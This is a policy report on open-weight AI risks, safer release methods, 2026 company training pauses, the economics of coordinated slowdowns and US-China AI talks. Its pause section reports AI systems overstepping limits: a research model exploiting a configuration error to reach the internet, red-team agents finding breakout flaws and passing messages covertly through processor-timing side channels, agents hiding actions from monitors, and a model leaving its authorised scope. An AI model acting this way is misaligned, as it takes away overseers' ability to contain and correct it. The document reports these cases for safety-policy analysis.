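The US government has encouraged open models, notably in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Next Web reports that the government's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk apparently doesn't cover open-source models so far. Leaving them out makes little sense for safety. If a reviewer misses a problem in a closed model, the developer can still correct it after launch, but for an open model the review is the last chance to do so. CAISI does test open models, though it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release.

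Fu notes in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that Chinese companies mostly favour open development. They promote open weights partly as a tool for defenders, who can inspect a model, change it and run it themselves. The Straits Times reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced closed US models endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chinese standards also envisage outside evaluators and security researchers testing and auditing open models.

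This support fits poorly with the growing official concern about loss of control. Chinese regulators have no way to enforce President Xi's demand for human control once a company has published a model's weights. They could order Moonshot to stop offering Kimi K3, but they could not make someone in another country delete a copy.

Developers also set very different rules for themselves. The Centre for Future Generations reports that OpenAI promised to test its planned open-weight model under its Preparedness Framework, then delayed the release over safety concerns. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment under its own safety framework. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure how much a model would help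 someone build a weapon, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for this.

### Safer ways to release a model

A developer should test a model in the form an attacker would use. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase biological ability. This is a much better test than counting refusals, because an attacker can remove them. However, slight increases can add up over several releases, and attackers may later find better ways to retrain the model.

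In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and looks for problems at each stage. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in their tests. Moonshot published the weights anyway. The eleven days between the launch and the planned release date gave outsiders enough time to find a problem but hardly enough time for anyone to fix it. A stage like this protects people only if the developer decides beforehand which results would delay the next stage.

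The Centre for Future Generations proposes formal tiers of openness, in which a developer may open a model further only after showing credible evidence that it can manage the risks. An early tier might give approved researchers access to the weights, which would allow much of the inspection that Fu wants. The researchers would have to work on secure machines, though. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

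Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out texts relevant to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

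Filtering works best for specialised facts that most users never need. It offers much less protection against cyberattacks or self-replication, which depend on the same programming skills that make a coding agent useful.

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attackers' retraining while they trained a model, and adjusted the model until its safeguards held. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) then showed that small changes to the attack could break those safeguards. An attacker with a private copy of the model can keep trying indefinitely, and the developer can't strengthen that copy.

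AISI concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. If an altered version of a model would be very dangerous, reducing the risk is not enough to justify publishing the weights. The developer could keep them private for a year and offer the model through its own service, which would give defenders more time than the present lag does. But the extra time would last only until another company published an equally capable model.

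## Slowing or stopping AI development

Rivals can soon build whatever one developer holds back, so people who want to slow AI development have to persuade or compel several developers to slow down together. Each developer also has to trust that the others are slowing down.

People use "pause" for measures of very different scope. The smallest is a halt to one training run, which staff can order within minutes while the rest of the company keeps working. In a company pause, managers stop a whole category of work, such as all reinforcement learning, until a condition is met. A coordinated slowdown puts several developers under the same limits. A ban makes it illegal to build a certain kind of system. AI companies have halted runs and paused their own work in 2026, but nobody has yet achieved a coordinated slowdown or a ban.

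### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. Longer stoppages followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
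| OpenAI, summer | Training by reward on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of such training | Still on hold on 18 August | Evidence from smaller runs about safeguards and behaviour |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Offline training and repairs to security flaws |
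| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Better detection of misuse |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during OpenAI's summer pause. Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

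OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then, OpenAI had built an offline environment in which agents practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. It also had teams of agents try to break out. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection or shared files, using tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. Other agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training.

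The pause produced useful work, but outsiders can't tell whether it was enough. OpenAI said its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

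OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and so gave up a product rather than research time. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. In November, OpenAI presented it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time.

Anthropic's November delay is unusual because no incident triggered it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. At least one rival, Google, was not waiting and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

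### Why it is hard to pause alone

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause for a year. The table shows how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **A continues** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

A and B each get 20 from a joint pause and 10 from a race, so both prefer the pause. But whatever B does, A gains 10 by continuing. If B pauses, A gets 30 instead of 20, and if B continues, A gets 10 instead of nothing. The same is true for B, so both continue and end up worse off than if they had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

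A penalty can change the result. Suppose the developers agree to pause, and anyone caught continuing loses 30. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating brings a gain of 10 and an average loss of 30*p*. The pause holds only if 30*p* is greater than 10, which means that detection has to be likelier than one in three. In general:

*chance of detection > gain from cheating / penalty*

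The required chance of detection rises with the value of a lead. If developers believed that a few months' head start in automated research could grow into a permanent advantage, the gain from cheating might be 24 instead of 10, and inspectors would have to catch 80% of cheats. If the gain were more than 30, even catching every cheat would not be enough without a heavier penalty.

False accusations also weaken an agreement. If inspectors accuse an honest developer 10% of the time, the developer loses 3 on average, and inspectors have to catch more than 43% of cheats for honesty to be worthwhile.

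The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the developers think the technology is. Suppose both become convinced that each faces an extra expected loss of 15 if either continues. If B pauses, A now gets 15 by continuing and 20 by pausing, so A would rather pause. But if B continues, A still does better by continuing, losing 5 instead of 15. Each will then pause if it trusts the other to do the same, even without a penalty. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore partly replace inspection, and a developer who thinks the danger is small will want much stronger guarantees.

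Companies that want to coordinate a slowdown also face competition law, since an agreement among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a practical problem for AI companies. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

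### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to detect. Suppose an agreement forbids runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three US state laws. If each AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach that limit in 90 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 48 megawatts. The developer would have to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers, arrange the electricity and remove the heat, all of which leave traces that inspectors can look for.

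It is hard to tell from outside what a data centre's chips are being used for, because a data centre that serves customers may use as much power as one that trains models. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise, because much of it consists of running a model on tasks, just as customers do. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

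A developer can also rent chips in another country, which an inspector counting only domestic chips would miss. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

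Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see much more. They could read the training schedule, check that a paused run had really stopped, and ask staff what they were working on. Banks already have government supervisors who work alongside their employees. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI suggest that embedded evaluators can find important problems. But they can check only the company that admits them, so they couldn't detect a secret project elsewhere.

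A pause would be hardest to verify for research that needs little computing power. An experiment one hundredth the size of the forbidden run would need only about 320 chips for the same 90 days. A better scaffold, like those the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, may need no training. A researcher could also think of a better training method and not tell anyone until the pause ended.

A fixed limit on training computation would become less restrictive as methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Developers could then train models in two years that would break the limit now. Negotiators could lower the limit each year. They could also base it on what models can do, but they would then depend on tests that a model might recognise.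 A pause on large runs would probably also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work.

Even perfect inspection of developers wouldn't cover open-weight models, because people can go on altering and running the copies they already have.

### Amodei's speed limit

The most detailed plan for a slowdown comes from Amodei (2026), who heads a company that would have to follow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent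 botnet.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so he thought safety researchers would have had little to study. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time to work on alignment.

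He proposed three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

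Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. His essay links the goal of "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name, and he says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) turns to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the proposal's main elements as risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before continuing. The waiting period would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself, with an exemption for safety research.

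A waiting period would slow AI development most when research is moving fastest. Suppose each new model is essential to building the next, and a generation takes 180 days. A 60-day wait would stretch that to 240 days and cut the pace by a quarter. If automation had already shortened the generation to 30 days, the same wait would stretch it to 90 days and cut the pace by two-thirds. In terms of Ord's model, the wait sets a minimum generation time, so progress can't accelerate without limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait would stretch a 30-day generation to only 44 days.

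The rule would be weaker if the research did not require new models, because older ones could continue it during the wait. A company might also split a large advance into many small updates and argue that none was a new frontier model. Congress would have to define how much improvement triggers a wait, and measure it from the last wait, not just from the last update.

Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the leading company's guidance. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit it. The November essay answers part of this objection by asking Congress to set the rules. But Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded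 an AI video company, argued that the regulator would then be the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

These are good reasons to divide the power to stop a model among a company, outside evaluators and a regulator whose decisions a court can review. Karpf's criticism applies even more strongly to leaving the decision with each company.

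In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the plan asks for too little. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that this works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. If even the best practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes, the strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence in return for adopting those practices.

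### Proposals for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that could end once there was scientific consensus and public support. Some members of the US Congress want to go further. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

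Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders have reason to discount that assurance, since in February the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

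A ban on superintelligence would remove the temptation to interpret a limit on the pace of AI development loosely, but its drafters would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. A law that covered only systems that had already surpassed people would come too late, while one that covered systems that might do so after further training would require regulators to predict the results of that training, which nobody can do reliably.

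A ban in the United States also wouldn't bind China. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American ban might delay the most advanced models by no more than that. Supporters of a ban can reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. That argument is strong if superintelligence would escape everyone's control, but much weaker if the first country to build it could use it as a weapon. Governments that can't tell which is more likely will probably prepare for the second.

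### Objections to slowing down

According to VOA, President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He considers the technology "almost completely good" but accepts that it has some bad elements and that people have to watch it. His main objection is that rules could destroy its potential.

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Suppose AI will eventually cure a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, and a slowdown postpones the cure by one year. Counting only deaths, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of a billion-death catastrophe by more than 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change, so this calculation can't settle the argument, but it shows that a person can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want to delay it. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases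 within five to ten years, is an example.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back models without an agreement. But these delays have mostly lasted weeks, and a company in a close race has less reason to accept a delay of a year. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path", though he didn't say this required a slowdown.

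US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a different reason to continue AI development, calling a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A six-week slowdown by every US company would reduce a six-month lead by about 23%, or a 12-month lead by about 12%. The United States could absorb one such slowdown, but not one every few months.

### The Manchester Compact

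British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to get governments to agree on common principles while the United Kingdom chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for what he calls a Manchester Compact:

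- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is much more demanding than it sounds. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute, in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the G20 countries enforced the guardrail literally, they would have to forbid today's frontier models. They are more likely to enforce only its second half, which requires that people be able to notice a failure and intervene.

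None of the guardrails limits how fast companies may develop AI or specifies who could order a company to stop. They could still support a slowdown later, because governments would need incident reports and independent checks to enforce it.

The compact's timing is another weakness. Burnham wants leaders to agree it at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, which would at least give negotiators something specific to discuss. Any compact would also need the support of a US president who opposes global regulation of AI.

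### Washington and Beijing

Any slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would need China's cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the leaders' next summit, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents.

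Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though Trump said they had not discussed what superintelligence means. The most specific result, which Bessent described on television the next day, is an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

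This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it limits how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it, and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and so be involved in a decision without controlling it.

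The alert channel could be more useful in the short term. If an agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a prompt warning might persuade the Chinese government that the attack was an accident. Neither government would learn from the channel whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model.

China publicly supports human control of AI but resists rigid rules. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An objection raised in Chinese state media is that a comprehensive AI law would be too rigid, and this applies equally to a speed limit with fixed numbers. A limit that an agency could adjust, like the extendable waiting period Amodei proposes, would partly address this objection.

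China also has less to gain from a joint pause because it is behind. In the two-developer example, suppose a joint pause is worth only 12 to the developer in second place, since it would stay second. Its gain from cheating would rise from 10 to 18, and inspectors would have to catch more than 60% of cheats instead of a third. US chip restrictions add to this problem by giving Beijing reason to suspect that any proposal to slow down is meant to keep China behind. But they also make cheating harder, since a country with fewer advanced chips has fewer places to hide a large training run. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions while negotiating, so he would have to offer China something else to make a pause worth keeping.
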